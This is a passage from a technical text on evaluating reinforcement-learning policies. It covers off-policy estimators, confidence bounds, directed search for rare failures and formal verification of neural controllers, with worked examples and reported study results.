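Leaving out the later ratios does not change the average, because each has an expected value of 1 under the behaviour policy. In the engine example, the estimate becomes 1.84, which is closer to the true value. The method helps only if some rewards arrive before the end of the episode. In Racetrack, the only reward comes at the last step, so both methods give the same estimate.

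Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. The estimate is a weighted average of the observed returns, so one very large weight cannot push it outside their range. It has some bias in small samples but usually much less variance. For the engine log, it gives 2.22, the return of the one matching episode. If no episode matches, the estimate is undefined, as happened in 21 of the 40 logs of ten-step episodes that Rawat simulated.

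### The problem with long episodes

Suppose the behaviour policy chooses evenly between two actions, and the new policy picks the first one 90% of the time. The ratio at each step is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for the first action and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the second. Its average is 1, but its second moment, the average of its square, is

$$0.5 \times 1.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 1.64$$

The second moments multiply from step to step, so the second moment of the weight is about 141 after 10 steps and about 5.5 × 10¹⁰ after 50. A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of logged episodes by this figure to estimate how many episodes of the new policy would be equally informative. By that rule, 1,000 logged episodes of 10 steps are about as informative as seven episodes of the new policy, and with 50 steps it takes about 55 billion logged episodes to match one.

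This happens because the log almost never contains the most informative episodes. In more than half of its 50-step episodes, the new policy takes the first action at least 45 times. A policy that chooses evenly between two actions does so in about one episode in 475 million.

The log may not reveal the problem, because the observed variance is small when the log contains none of the rare, extreme weights. In Rawat's main simulation, the exact variance of the weight rose from 2.8 at 4 steps to 5.8 billion at 64. The variance estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes was lower at 64 steps than at 32, although the true variance cannot fall as the number of steps increases.

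Marginalised importance sampling reduces the variance by comparing how often the two policies reach each state. In a Markov decision process, the route to a state does not affect what happens next, so the evaluator can replace the product over all earlier actions with a single ratio of state frequencies. In Rawat's simulation, the variance of that ratio was only 6.28 at 64 steps.

The recorded state must then contain everything that affects the future. In *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?*, Qiu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) study how late deliveries affect customers of Uber's food service, whose beliefs and preferences are not logged. They explain that when states are not fully observed, the variance of general-purpose methods usually grows exponentially with the number of steps. They therefore estimate only the effect of a small change in the current rate of delays, which is much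 easier than evaluating a very different policy.

### Fitted Q-evaluation and the doubly robust estimator

Fitted Q-evaluation does not use weights. It estimates Q^π(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the new policy afterwards. The evaluator starts at the last step, where only the immediate reward matters, and works backwards. At each step, a regression on the logged data predicts the reward plus the value of what the new policy would do next:

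$$\hat{Q}_t(s,a) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s_{t+1})\, \hat{Q}_{t+1}(s_{t+1}, a') \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\ a_t = a \right], \qquad \hat{Q}_T = 0$$

This method estimates J(π) by averaging Q̂₀ over the start states and the new policy's first actions. It can combine parts of different episodes. If one logged car braked before a bend and another accelerated out of it, the evaluator can estimate the value of doing both, even if no logged car did both.

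Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities, but it depends heavily on the regression. Standard guarantees require Bellman completeness, meaning the regression can represent the correct target for the previous step, whatever function it produces for the current one. This is stronger than being able to represent the true Q^π. If completeness fails, errors from later steps can carry over into earlier ones.

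The doubly robust estimator starts with the fitted prediction and corrects it with the logged rewards, again working backwards:

$$\hat{V}_t = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s_t)\,\hat{Q}(s_t,a) + \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}\left( r_t + \gamma \hat{V}_{t+1} - \hat{Q}(s_t,a_t) \right)$$

In a single decision, for example, the new policy might accelerate with probability 0.9 and the behaviour policy with probability 0.5. The fitted model predicts a return of 80 for accelerating and 40 for braking, which gives the new policy a value of 76. The prediction for braking is correct, but accelerating actually earns 70. Half the logged cars accelerated, and each of them contributes a correction of (0.9/0.5) × (70 − 80) = −18. The average correction over all logged cars is −9, which lowers the estimate to the true value of 67.

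The estimator is correct on average if either the action probabilities or the fitted values are correct, provided the evaluator fits the values on separate episodes. It can still have high variance, because the corrections contain the same ratios that cause high variance in importance sampling.

### When the log lacks what the new policy does

None of these methods can learn from the log about an action that never appears in it. Suppose the cautious drivers in the log always chose the wide road, and 95% of them reached the goal. The new policy takes the wide road in 70% of episodes, but in the other 30% it cuts through the narrow gap and reaches the goal only half the time. Its true success rate is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 81.5%.

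Importance sampling would give 66.5%, because it counts the missing episodes as zero. Weighted importance sampling would give 95%, because it averages only over the wide road. Fitted Q-evaluation would give whatever the regression happens to predict for the gap. Another million episodes from the same drivers would make the first two estimates more precise but still wrong.

The reward scale also affects the direction of the error. If a crash counts as −50 instead of 0, leaving out episodes that end in crashes makes the policy look better than it is. The average weight is a partial check. It should be close to 1, and here it is 0.7. In long episodes, however, it can also fall below 1 because the sample happens to miss the rare large weights.

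Real logs often cover a narrow range of actions because people avoid those they consider risky. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of controlling a drone network in which 97% of the data follow a single conservative rule.

Theorists describe the degree of coverage with a number C, which is larger when the log matches the new policy less well. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove an error bound for LSTDQ, a method that models the value as a weighted sum of known features. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out constants and terms that vanish faster as the sample grows, the bound is

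$$|\hat{J} - J(\pi)| \lesssim \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where V_max is the largest possible value and n is the number of logged transitions. If C is 100 times as large, the evaluator needs 100 times as much data for the same accuracy.

The simplest definition of C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in some state and how often the log contains that action in that state. If the log lacks even one state-action combination that the new policy uses, C is infinite. Amortila and colleagues instead measure whether the log covers the relevant features and how those features change over time. For example, if a car's prospects depend only on its speed and its distance from the walls, other narrow stretches of road could provide information about the gap. Their result does not require Bellman completeness, but the true value must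 fit the chosen features.

Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that when C is infinite, consistent improvement of a policy from logged data is impossible without further assumptions. If coverage is poor, Steier recommends reporting an interval and delaying deployment until more data are available. Filling a gap like the one in Racetrack would require data from drivers who behave differently.

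### How the estimators compare

Rawat compared seven estimators on a simulated programme of home visits to families. The state is one of five levels of family functioning, and at each step the policy decides whether to make an extra visit. The behaviour policy makes an extra visit with probability between 20% and 60%. The new policy makes one with probability 90% in the two neediest states and 10% in the others. The errors below are root mean squared errors over 500 simulated logs.

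| Estimator | Error with 2,000 episodes of 16 steps | Error relative to true value with 500 episodes of 64 steps | Share of 95% intervals containing the true value, 1,000 episodes of 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 0.11 | 3% | Not measured |
| Marginalised importance sampling | 0.21 | 13% | Not measured |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.34 | 21% | Not measured |
| Doubly robust | 0.37 | 124% | 94.5% |
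| Weighted importance sampling | 0.46 | 29% | Not measured |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 0.60 | 206% | 95.3% |
| Trajectory importance sampling | 1.56 | 285% | 94.3% |

The direct method estimates the transition probabilities and rewards from the log, then uses them to calculate the policy's value. When a problem has few enough states to list in a table, fitted Q-evaluation gives the same result.

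The intervals contained the true value about as often as they should at eight steps, where the variance of the weight is only 14.4. This result is weak evidence that the same formulas would work at 64 steps, where even 100,000 episodes gave a misleading estimate of the variance.

The direct method also had the advantage of a model that could represent the environment exactly. When Rawat gave it a wrong model, with 500 episodes of 16 steps, its bias rose from nearly zero to 0.38. The doubly robust estimator had almost no bias with a wrong model, but its total error was still larger than the direct method's, at 0.78 compared with 0.41. More data would reduce the random part of the error but not the bias. If the random part shrank at the usual rate, the two methods would have about equal total error at 2,000 episodes.

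Wrong action probabilities increased the error far more. The error of per-decision importance sampling rose from 1.14 to 86.7, and that of the doubly robust estimator rose from 0.76 to 6.42 even with a correct model.

A larger comparison produced a very different ranking. Yu, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested six existing estimators on 6,700 combinations of dataset and policy from four simulated domains: grid navigation, tumour treatment, vehicle dispatch and intensive care for sepsis. A weighted form of per-decision importance sampling was the most accurate of the six in every domain except grid navigation, where a fitted model of the environment did best. In vehicle dispatch, the weighted estimator had a mean error of 0.57, compared with 13.2 for fitted Q-evaluation.

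The size of the logs probably explains much of the difference. Rawat's home-visit problem has only ten combinations of state and action, and each log had hundreds of episodes. The dispatch logs had 4 to 24 episodes and may have lacked many of the combinations that mattered to the new policy. An evaluator choosing a method should therefore try the candidates on a simulated problem with a similar episode length and amount of data.

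Yu and colleagues also propose a new estimator, a neural network trained on thousands of synthetic problems with known answers. Its error was 20% to 67% lower than the best existing method's in each domain. However, the synthetic problems came from the same four domains. When the researchers replaced the rewards in those problems with random ones, the network's error more than doubled in every domain.

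### A lower bound instead of an estimate

Before replacing a policy, people usually want to know whether the new one is at least as good. They can check this with high-confidence off-policy evaluation, which gives a lower bound on the new policy's value that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

Ordinary bounds work badly here because they depend on the largest possible outcome, which importance weights can make enormous. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows this with 100,000 episodes of a simplified mountain-car task, where returns were scaled to between 0 and 1. The largest weighted return in the data was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion.

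Their solution is to cap every weighted return at a threshold c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. If Y_i is the smaller of w_iG_i and c, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$J(\pi) \ge \bar{Y} - \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{v}\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

where v̂ is the sample variance of the capped returns. A low cap removes too much of the average, while a high one makes the last term large. Thomas and colleagues choose c using a twentieth of the data and calculate the bound from the rest, because the guarantee requires a cap that does not depend on the data used for the bound.

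In the mountain-car task, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the paper's 95% lower bound was 0.154. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, and the empirical Bernstein bound without a cap gave −129,703. The value being estimated cannot be negative, so these last two bounds are useless.

Thomas and colleagues also evaluated an advertising policy in a simulator built from a large company's website data, where confirming a 12% improvement took millions of episodes, each only 20 decisions long. The current policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per episode, and the new one about 0.086. With 2 million logged episodes, the lower bound on the new policy's value was 0.077, just above the current policy's value, and with 5 million it was 0.0803.

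Missing coverage makes this bound lower but does not invalidate it, as long as returns cannot be negative. Wrong action probabilities can invalidate it.

When data are scarce, evaluators often accept an approximate bound. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2016) combines a learned model of the environment with bootstrapping. The evaluator draws many new datasets from the logged episodes, with replacement, and repeats the estimate on each. The 5th percentile of these estimates is an approximate 95% lower bound.

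All of these bounds concern the average return. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead gives intervals for the return of a single episode. Its guarantees are asymptotic, so they may not hold with a small log, and they depend on how accurately the weights and returns are estimated.

### Testing a policy while it learns offline

In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022) use approximate lower bounds on the value of a policy that is still learning from logged data. They train the policy on one part of the data, estimate the bound on the other, and use the bound to decide when the policy is ready to deploy. In a longer study by three of the four researchers, *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024), a policy passes once its lower bound exceeds the value of the behaviour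 policy.

In Mountain Car, each round added 20 episodes for training and used 280 fresh ones for testing. With double DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the values of actions, an estimator using a learned model of the environment and the weighted doubly robust estimator both detected an improvement by the fourth round. Averaged over training, their bounds differed from the true value by about 8 and 6, respectively. The bound from weighted importance sampling differed by 49 and did not detect the improvement in any of the ten rounds. Its error fell to 29 when the new policy simply imitated the old one, because the weights were then less extreme.

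Both simulated tasks in the study have easily modelled dynamics, which favours model-based estimators. Stopping at the first pass raises the error rate here too. Each test has an error rate near 5%, but a policy no better than the old one could pass at least one of ten independent tests about 40% of the time. A guarantee for the whole process would therefore need intervals that remain valid under continuous monitoring.

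*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends that even after a policy passes a conservative off-policy evaluation, it should start with limited control or behind a safety layer.

### Sepsis treatment from hospital records

Sepsis is a severe infection with organ failure and a leading cause of death in intensive care. Researchers have used hospital records to learn policies for treating it, but they cannot let those policies treat patients just to check an estimate. Abdelwahed and colleagues trained a policy on 70% of the patients in a set of records called MIMIC-III and evaluated it on the other 30%. Their estimators disagreed about whether it was better than the doctors:

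| Estimator | Average estimate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | Slightly above the doctors | Not above the doctors |
| Learned model | Did not detect an improvement | Did not detect an improvement |
| Weighted doubly robust | Above the doctors | Above the doctors |

The case for the new policy depends on the doubly robust result. Abdelwahed and colleagues argue that this method suits the problem because it needs only action values. A full model must predict how a patient's many measurements will change and when the patient will die, which proved too difficult.

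There are good reasons to doubt the result. The researchers had predicted that importance sampling would work well because the episodes were short and the learned policy stayed close to the doctors' decisions, but the importance sampling lower bound did not show an improvement. They also tested the policy on the same patients in all 20 rounds, which they acknowledge weakens the guarantee. Without a known true value, we cannot tell which estimator was right, so the study does not establish that the policy would save lives.

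Rawat reaches a similar conclusion about offline studies of sepsis and ventilation in general. Their results can change with reward weighting, noise and missing data, and are not evidence that patients would do better under the recommended treatments. Information that doctors saw but did not record is another source of error. Rawat describes a sepsis simulator in which the doctor knows whether a patient has diabetes but the log records this only partially. A method that used other clinical observations to correct for the missing information ranked policies correctly in 82% to 100% of test cases where ordinary estimators failed.

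The sepsis simulation of Yu and colleagues gives the true values of policies, which hospital records do not. In that simulation, weighted per-decision importance sampling had a mean error of 0.20, and fitted Q-evaluation had a mean error of 0.47. But the recorded state determines what happens next in the simulation, so these errors don't measure how much unrecorded illness distorts an estimate from a real hospital.

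Randomising treatments rules out hidden reasons for the logged decisions and makes the action probabilities known. Rawat describes the HeartSteps trial, in which a phone app sent activity suggestions with probability 0.6 at each available decision time. Using data from 37 participants, researchers estimated that sending suggestions only at home or work would increase steps in the following half hour by about 22%, compared with sending none. The 95% interval for the difference on a logarithmic scale was −0.016 to 0.402, so the data were compatible with no benefit.

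## Searching for failures and proving their absence

Random testing finds rare failures only by chance. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained simulated humanoids to stand without falling. The median policy fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, and training took fewer episodes than that. A test of ordinary length would probably find no falls and leave the impression that the policy never fails.

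A tester who suspects such failures can search for them deliberately and, if none turn up, try to prove that none exist.

### Directed search

A directed search concentrates on the situations where failure seems most likely. Uesato and colleagues did this by choosing start states. The finished policy failed too rarely to show which start states were dangerous, so they used data from earlier in training, when the policy failed more often. They trained a neural network on these data to predict the probability of failure from each start state. The search then drew a batch of ordinary start states, ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed.

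They compared this with random testing and with replaying the start states that had caused failures in training. The table gives the lowest, median and highest expected number of episodes to the first failure across five policies. In the driving task, a failure is a collision with a wall.

| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Learned predictor | 3 / 5 / 11 | 19 / 33 / 56 |
| Replay of training failures | No usable failures to replay | 9,000 / 10,000 / 220,000 |
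| Random testing | 200 / 1,000 / 2,700 | 60,000 / 110,000 / 180,000 |

For the humanoid, the expected time to a failure fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

A directed search exaggerates the failure rate, but importance sampling can correct for this. Here the weights apply to start states instead of actions. If p(x) is the normal probability of start state x and f(x) is its predicted probability of failure, the tester draws start states from

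$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

and multiplies each observed failure by p(x)/q(x). The variance of the estimate depends on the sum of p(x)²f(x)/q(x) over all start states, and this choice of q makes that sum as small as possible if the predictions are correct. Wrong predictions make the estimate less precise but leave it correct on average, as long as f(x) is never zero where the policy can fail.

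Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three at 95% confidence took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 on the driving task, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 on the humanoid task. The humanoid saving is about 34-fold, compared with more than 3,000-fold for finding one failure. Estimation takes far more episodes because it has to account for every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first.

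The method assumes that the finished policy fails in ways similar to its weaker predecessors. If training introduced a new kind of failure, the predictor may rate the start states that lead to it as safe, and a short test will then usually underestimate the risk.

Later work applies importance sampling to other sources of failure. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses it for a Go2 robot that fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. Random testing would take about 280,000 runs to produce 100 failures. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) study failures from random variation in an agent's actions. They alter the model's weights to make a chosen event more common, then correct for the change. They test models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters on more than 300 events,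 with probabilities as low as one in a billion.

Adaptive stress testing controls what happens during an episode, such as sensor noise, the braking of nearby cars or the movement of pedestrians. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee and Mengshoel, 2018) treats the search as a separate reinforcement learning problem, in which a second learner chooses the disturbances and tries to find the most likely path to a failure. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) describes two other parts of this learner's reward, a penalty for episodes that end without a failure and an optional score for distinguishing among those episodes. An extension of the method finds failures that occur in one system but not in another, which could help a developer compare an updated policy with the old one.

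The most likely failure is not always informative. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided, and often repeats the same types. They found a wider range of failures when they added knowledge about driving to the search.

Importance splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. For a driving policy, the levels could be coming within 5 metres of another car, then 2 metres, then half a metre, then colliding. The probability of a collision is the product of the probabilities of reaching each level from the one before:

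$$P(\text{failure}) = P(L_1)\,P(L_2 \mid L_1)\cdots P(L_m \mid L_{m-1})$$

where L_m is the failure itself. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) applies this to a driving controller. At each level, the tester discards the runs that did not get close enough to a violation, replaces them with copies of the others, and simulates the copies again from an intermediate point.

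Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million, and there are six levels, each reached from the one before with probability 0.1. With 1,000 runs per level, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 23% in the ideal case. Random testing would need about 18.5 million episodes for the same precision. But splitting requires a simulator that can restart from the middle of an episode and a good measure of closeness to failure. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that efficiency also depends strongly on where the tester sets the levels.

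Fuzzing, a method borrowed from software testing, automatically generates many test inputs, often by altering earlier ones. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) notes that it usually needs little or no access to a policy's internals, so it transfers easily between policies. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) points out that two related search tools, STARLA and Indago, must first learn from tests labelled as passes or failures, and a policy that seldom fails provides few failures to label.

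A search that finds no failures doesn't prove that none exist, because it runs only some of the possible episodes and whatever guides it may be wrong about the rest. For one humanoid policy, replaying all the training failures produced no falls, although the policy did sometimes fall. Even very large random tests can miss failures. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) studied policies for CartPole, in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. One policy with a nearly perfect return failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled start states. At that rate, a tester would need about 25 million random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

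### Can any input lead to an unsafe action?

Formal verification uses mathematical reasoning to cover every state in a region at once. The simplest question concerns a single decision. Let f be the policy network, X a region of inputs and Y the set of unsafe outputs. The policy violates the property if

$$\exists\, x \in X : f(x) \in Y$$

For example, X could contain every sensor reading possible when an obstacle is directly ahead, and Y every output that makes the robot drive forward.

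A satisfiability solver searches directly for an input that makes the policy network produce an unsafe output. The tester writes the network and the unsafe condition as constraints, and the solver either returns an input that meets all of them, which is a real counterexample, or shows that none exists.

Exact answers can take a very long time to compute because of the network's activation functions. A ReLU neuron, one of the most common types, outputs max(z, 0), so it is either off or passes its input through unchanged. Fixing which neurons are on makes the rest of the problem linear and easy to solve, but two hidden layers of 16 neurons each have 2³² on/off combinations, or about 4.3 billion. Good solvers rule out most combinations without trying them. Even so, Marzari and colleagues, crediting work from 2017, note that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every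 case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

Bound propagation is usually faster, but its answer may be inconclusive. It calculates a range for each neuron from the ranges of its inputs. Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2022), in *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule for an input with range [l, u] and weight w:

$$l_{\text{new}} = \max(w,0)\,l + \min(w,0)\,u, \qquad u_{\text{new}} = \max(w,0)\,u + \min(w,0)\,l$$

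Multiplying an input's range by a negative weight swaps the two ends. The verifier adds the weighted ranges and the neuron's bias, then applies the activation function to both ends of the resulting range.

For example, a tiny driving network could have two inputs, the distance d to a wall in tens of metres and the speed v in tens of kilometres per hour. It calculates two scores and takes the action with the higher one:

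$$\text{brake} = \max(v - d,\ 0), \qquad \text{accelerate} = \max(v - 3.5,\ 0)$$

The property requires the car to brake whenever the wall is 10 to 20 metres away and the speed is 40 to 60 km/h, so d is between 1 and 2 and v is between 4 and 6. The brake score lies between 4 − 2 = 2 and 6 − 1 = 5, and the accelerate score lies between 0.5 and 2.5. These ranges overlap, so the verifier cannot yet rule out that the car accelerates.

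The overlap is misleading. A brake score of 2 requires a speed of 40 km/h, while an accelerate score of 2.5 requires 60 km/h, and the car cannot have both speeds at once. Splitting the region by speed solves the problem:

| Speed v | Brake score | Accelerate score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 | 2 to 5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Inconclusive |
| 4 to 5 | 2 to 4 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Always brakes |
| 5 to 6 | 3 to 5 | 1.5 to 2.5 | Always brakes |

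This repeated splitting is called branch and bound. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially. Many modern tools therefore use linear bounds, which track how each neuron depends on the inputs. Here a linear bound would show, without any splitting, that the brake score exceeds the accelerate score by 3.5 − d, which is at least 1.5.

A proof of safety requires that the calculated range contain no unsafe outputs. Marchesini and colleagues use an equivalent test, which requires every output to lie in the safe set. The survey by Marzari and colleagues defines a violation as a range that lies entirely inside the unsafe set. A policy that meets this definition is unsafe, but one that does not may still be unsafe for some inputs.

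In the survey's benchmarks, tools based on bound propagation scaled better than exact solvers as the number of properties grew, and α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl looked most promising. The tests used fully connected ReLU networks for small control and aircraft tasks. The survey also compares tools that map the whole set of unsafe inputs, which can show developers where a policy needs more training. In VCAS, an aircraft collision avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while RF-ProVe, a probabilistic method, found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds. RF-ProVe's result is useful for debugging, but it does not prove that inputs outside the region it found are safe.

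### From one decision to a whole episode

A proof about one decision does not establish that the episode ends safely. The car in the example always brakes, but at 60 km/h it needs about 17 metres to stop even under hard braking, so from 10 metres away it still hits the wall. A verifier that covers whole episodes must also include the environment. It starts with all possible start states, S₀, and calculates every state that could follow:

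$$S_{i+1} = \{\, f_{\text{env}}(s, \pi(s)) : s \in S_i \,\}$$

where f_env gives the next state. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for that number of steps. In practice, the verifier replaces each set with a slightly larger one that is easier to describe, and the excess can build up from step to step.

If an environment has a finite number of states, a model checker can list every state the policy can reach and calculate the exact probability of failure. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) did this for a policy that crosses a slippery frozen lake, and found an 18% probability of falling into the water. The tool needs only the policy's action in each state, so it works with a neural network of any design. The number of states is the main limit. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, COOL-MC handled an obstacle avoidance task with about 1.8 million reachable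 states but failed with 3 million. The largest Racetrack map described earlier has almost 150 million states.

The verifier also has to check the policy that will run. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) tested a policy that chooses its actions at random with learned probabilities. In a climbing game, the collision probability was 0 when the verifier considered only the most likely action in each state, but 1 when it considered all of the policy's possible actions. The property being checked set no time limit, so even a small risk at each step could eventually make a collision certain.

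### Using a verifier during training

A failed proof can show developers what to fix. In counterexample-guided training, a verifier checks the policy, finds where the proof fails, and uses that information to direct further training. This repeats until the verifier proves the property or the developers run out of time or memory.

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) is an early example. It divides the continuous state space into boxes and gives the network the bounds of a box instead of the exact state, so the network takes the same action everywhere inside that box. The verifier calculates which boxes can follow which, then checks the required properties on this finite set of transitions. If a property fails, Trainify splits the boxes where it failed and trains again with the smaller boxes.

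Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six control tasks, with networks ranging from two hidden layers of 16 neurons to three of 200. It proved the property in all 16 combinations of task, network and property. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks of the same sizes and checked them with another tool, Verisig 2.0. It proved the property in 8 of the 16 cases, was inconclusive in 2, and did not support the property in the other 6. The comparison therefore reflects differences in both training and verifiers.

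These are some of the results, with the average verification time per round:

| Task and property | Hidden layers | Trainify | Ordinary training, checked by Verisig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: reaches the hilltop | 2 × 16 | Proved, 27 s | Proved, 46 s |
| Mountain Car: reaches the hilltop | 2 × 200 | Proved, 29 s | Proved, 3,709 s |
| B1: reaches the target | 2 × 20 | Proved, 89 s | Proved, 5 s |
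| B2: reaches the target | 2 × 20 | Proved, 1 s | Inconclusive; 27 failures in simulation |
| CartPole: stays upright | 3 × 64 | Proved, 3,266 s | Not supported; 12 failures in simulation |

B1 and B2 are standard nonlinear control problems. Larger networks barely slow Trainify down, because it needs only one action per box and never analyses the network itself. Rewards were also similar to those from ordinary training. For the smaller Mountain Car network, for example, the two rewards were −112 and −116 (higher is better).

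The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of boxes. With 20 intervals per variable, a task with four variables has 160,000 boxes and one with ten has about 10 trillion. Trainify limits this growth by splitting only the variables that appear in the property. It assumes that the environment is deterministic and its equations are known. Some of its counterexamples may be states the system can never reach, which leads to unnecessary rounds of training.

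VESPA uses decision trees instead of neural networks as policies. Each branch of a tree compares one variable with a threshold, so a verifier can cut a box exactly where the policy's action changes. When a box of reachable states enters an unsafe region, VESPA traces it back to an earlier point where the policy could still recover. Half of the new training episodes start from such points, and the rest start normally. A new policy replaces the old one only if it does well enough in verification.

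König and colleagues compared VESPA with an otherwise identical loop that started every training episode normally. In the continuous version of Mountain Car, none of the 12 original policies was provably safe, which here means reaching the goal within 200 steps from every start state. VESPA produced a provably safe policy in 53 of 60 runs and the comparison loop in 46. Each VESPA run was paired with a comparison run that had the same starting policy and random seed. In 11 pairs only VESPA succeeded, and in 4 only the comparison loop did. A sign test gives a p-value of about 0.12, and the runs were not fully independent, so this is only weak evidence that the counterexamples helped. Most of the success came from repeated training and verification, which both methods used.

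The evidence from CartPole is stronger. The original policies were provably safe for an average of 63.8 steps. VESPA raised this to at least 85.1 in two rounds, while the comparison loop needed ten rounds to reach that level. The final averages were at least 92.7 for VESPA and at least 85.2 for the comparison loop. But no policy was proved safe for the full 200 steps, mainly because verification ran out of memory in 40 of VESPA's 48 runs. VESPA's average return also fell from 496 to 423, compared with 477 for the comparison loop. König and colleagues suggest that this happened because the extra training stopped at step 200, while the return covers 500 steps.

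A failed proof does not always mean the policy is unsafe, because the calculated sets may be too large. In a separate check on Mountain Car, however, 98.6% of the start regions without a proof contained a real failure.

Training can use the verifier's output in other ways. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning with Formal Verification* describes Marvel, which trains a controller to reduce an estimate of its worst possible safety violation. Marchesini and colleagues replace the full proof with a faster estimate from sampled inputs and use it to choose between policies. The estimate adds little to the training time, but it cannot prove that a policy is safe because the sampled range can miss the most dangerous outputs.

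### Certificates for unlimited time

Checking one step after another proves safety only up to the last step checked. A barrier certificate can prove it for an unlimited time. It is a function B that separates the states the system can reach from the unsafe ones. For a system that moves in steps, three conditions are enough:

1. B(s) ≤ 0 for every start state.
2. B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. If B(s) ≤ 0, then B is also at most 0 in every possible next state under the policy.

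The system starts where B is at most 0 and cannot leave that region, so it never becomes unsafe. For example, suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane. At each step, the policy halves this distance, and wind then moves the car by up to 0.3 metres. The car starts within 1 metre of the centre, and the kerb is 1.5 metres away from the centre. The function B(x) = |x| − 1 meets all three conditions, because a car within 1 metre of the centre is at most 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 metres away after the next step.

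A Lyapunov function is zero at a system's target, positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step. Under some technical conditions, this guarantees that the system approaches the target.

For complex systems, a neural network can learn the certificate. The verifier then looks for states that break one of the certificate's conditions, and training can continue on those states. *Learning Deep Neural Network Controllers for Dynamical Systems with Safety Guarantees* (Deshmukh, Kapinski and colleagues) uses barrier certificates in this way to guide the training of the policy itself.

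Meeting the conditions at thousands of sampled states is not enough, because a violation at a single unsampled state can invalidate the argument. Checking the third condition for every state involves the policy, the environment and the certificate together. Marzari and colleagues therefore conclude that learned certificates do not remove the need for verification, since the certificates themselves must be verified. They also note that verification over many steps has no standard benchmarks, which makes success rates from different studies hard to compare.

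### What a proof depends on

Passing a random test is weaker evidence when developers have tried many policies, but repeated attempts don't weaken a proof. If developers try 20 policies against a sound verifier, the one that passes has the verified property as surely as if it had been the first one tried. They can therefore use the verifier to guide training and still count its proof as evidence about the final policy.

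But the proof applies to a model of the environment. If the real cart has more friction than the model includes, the policy may fail in states the proof doesn't cover. Training against the same model can make this worse by favouring policies that rely on the model's errors. A verifier can allow for a range of friction values, but this makes the reachable sets larger and fewer proofs succeed. Justifying the range still requires measurements of the real system.

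Proofs also require small or simple systems. Those from Trainify and VESPA cover standard control tasks with few variables. The simulated humanoid has 21 joints, and dividing each joint angle into just ten intervals would give 10²¹ boxes. Directed search, however, found the humanoid's failures in a few dozen episodes. Policies with memory are even harder to verify because their actions depend on earlier observations. Marzari and colleagues list these policies and transformer networks among the open problems.

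Finally, someone has to write the property down. Marchesini and colleagues used three rules for robots in a simulated obstacle course, such as "if a hazard is too close in front, turn or reverse". These rules covered 98.7% of the unsafe states the robots visited. The researchers did not use such rules for Doggo, a four-legged robot, because writing them would have required detailed knowledge of how its legs move.

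## Measuring checkpoints during training

To select a checkpoint, developers pause training at intervals, run the current policy for some episodes with exploration switched off, save the policy with its result, and resume. When training ends, they choose one of the saved copies. The test episodes never enter the training data.

### The training curve and separate tests

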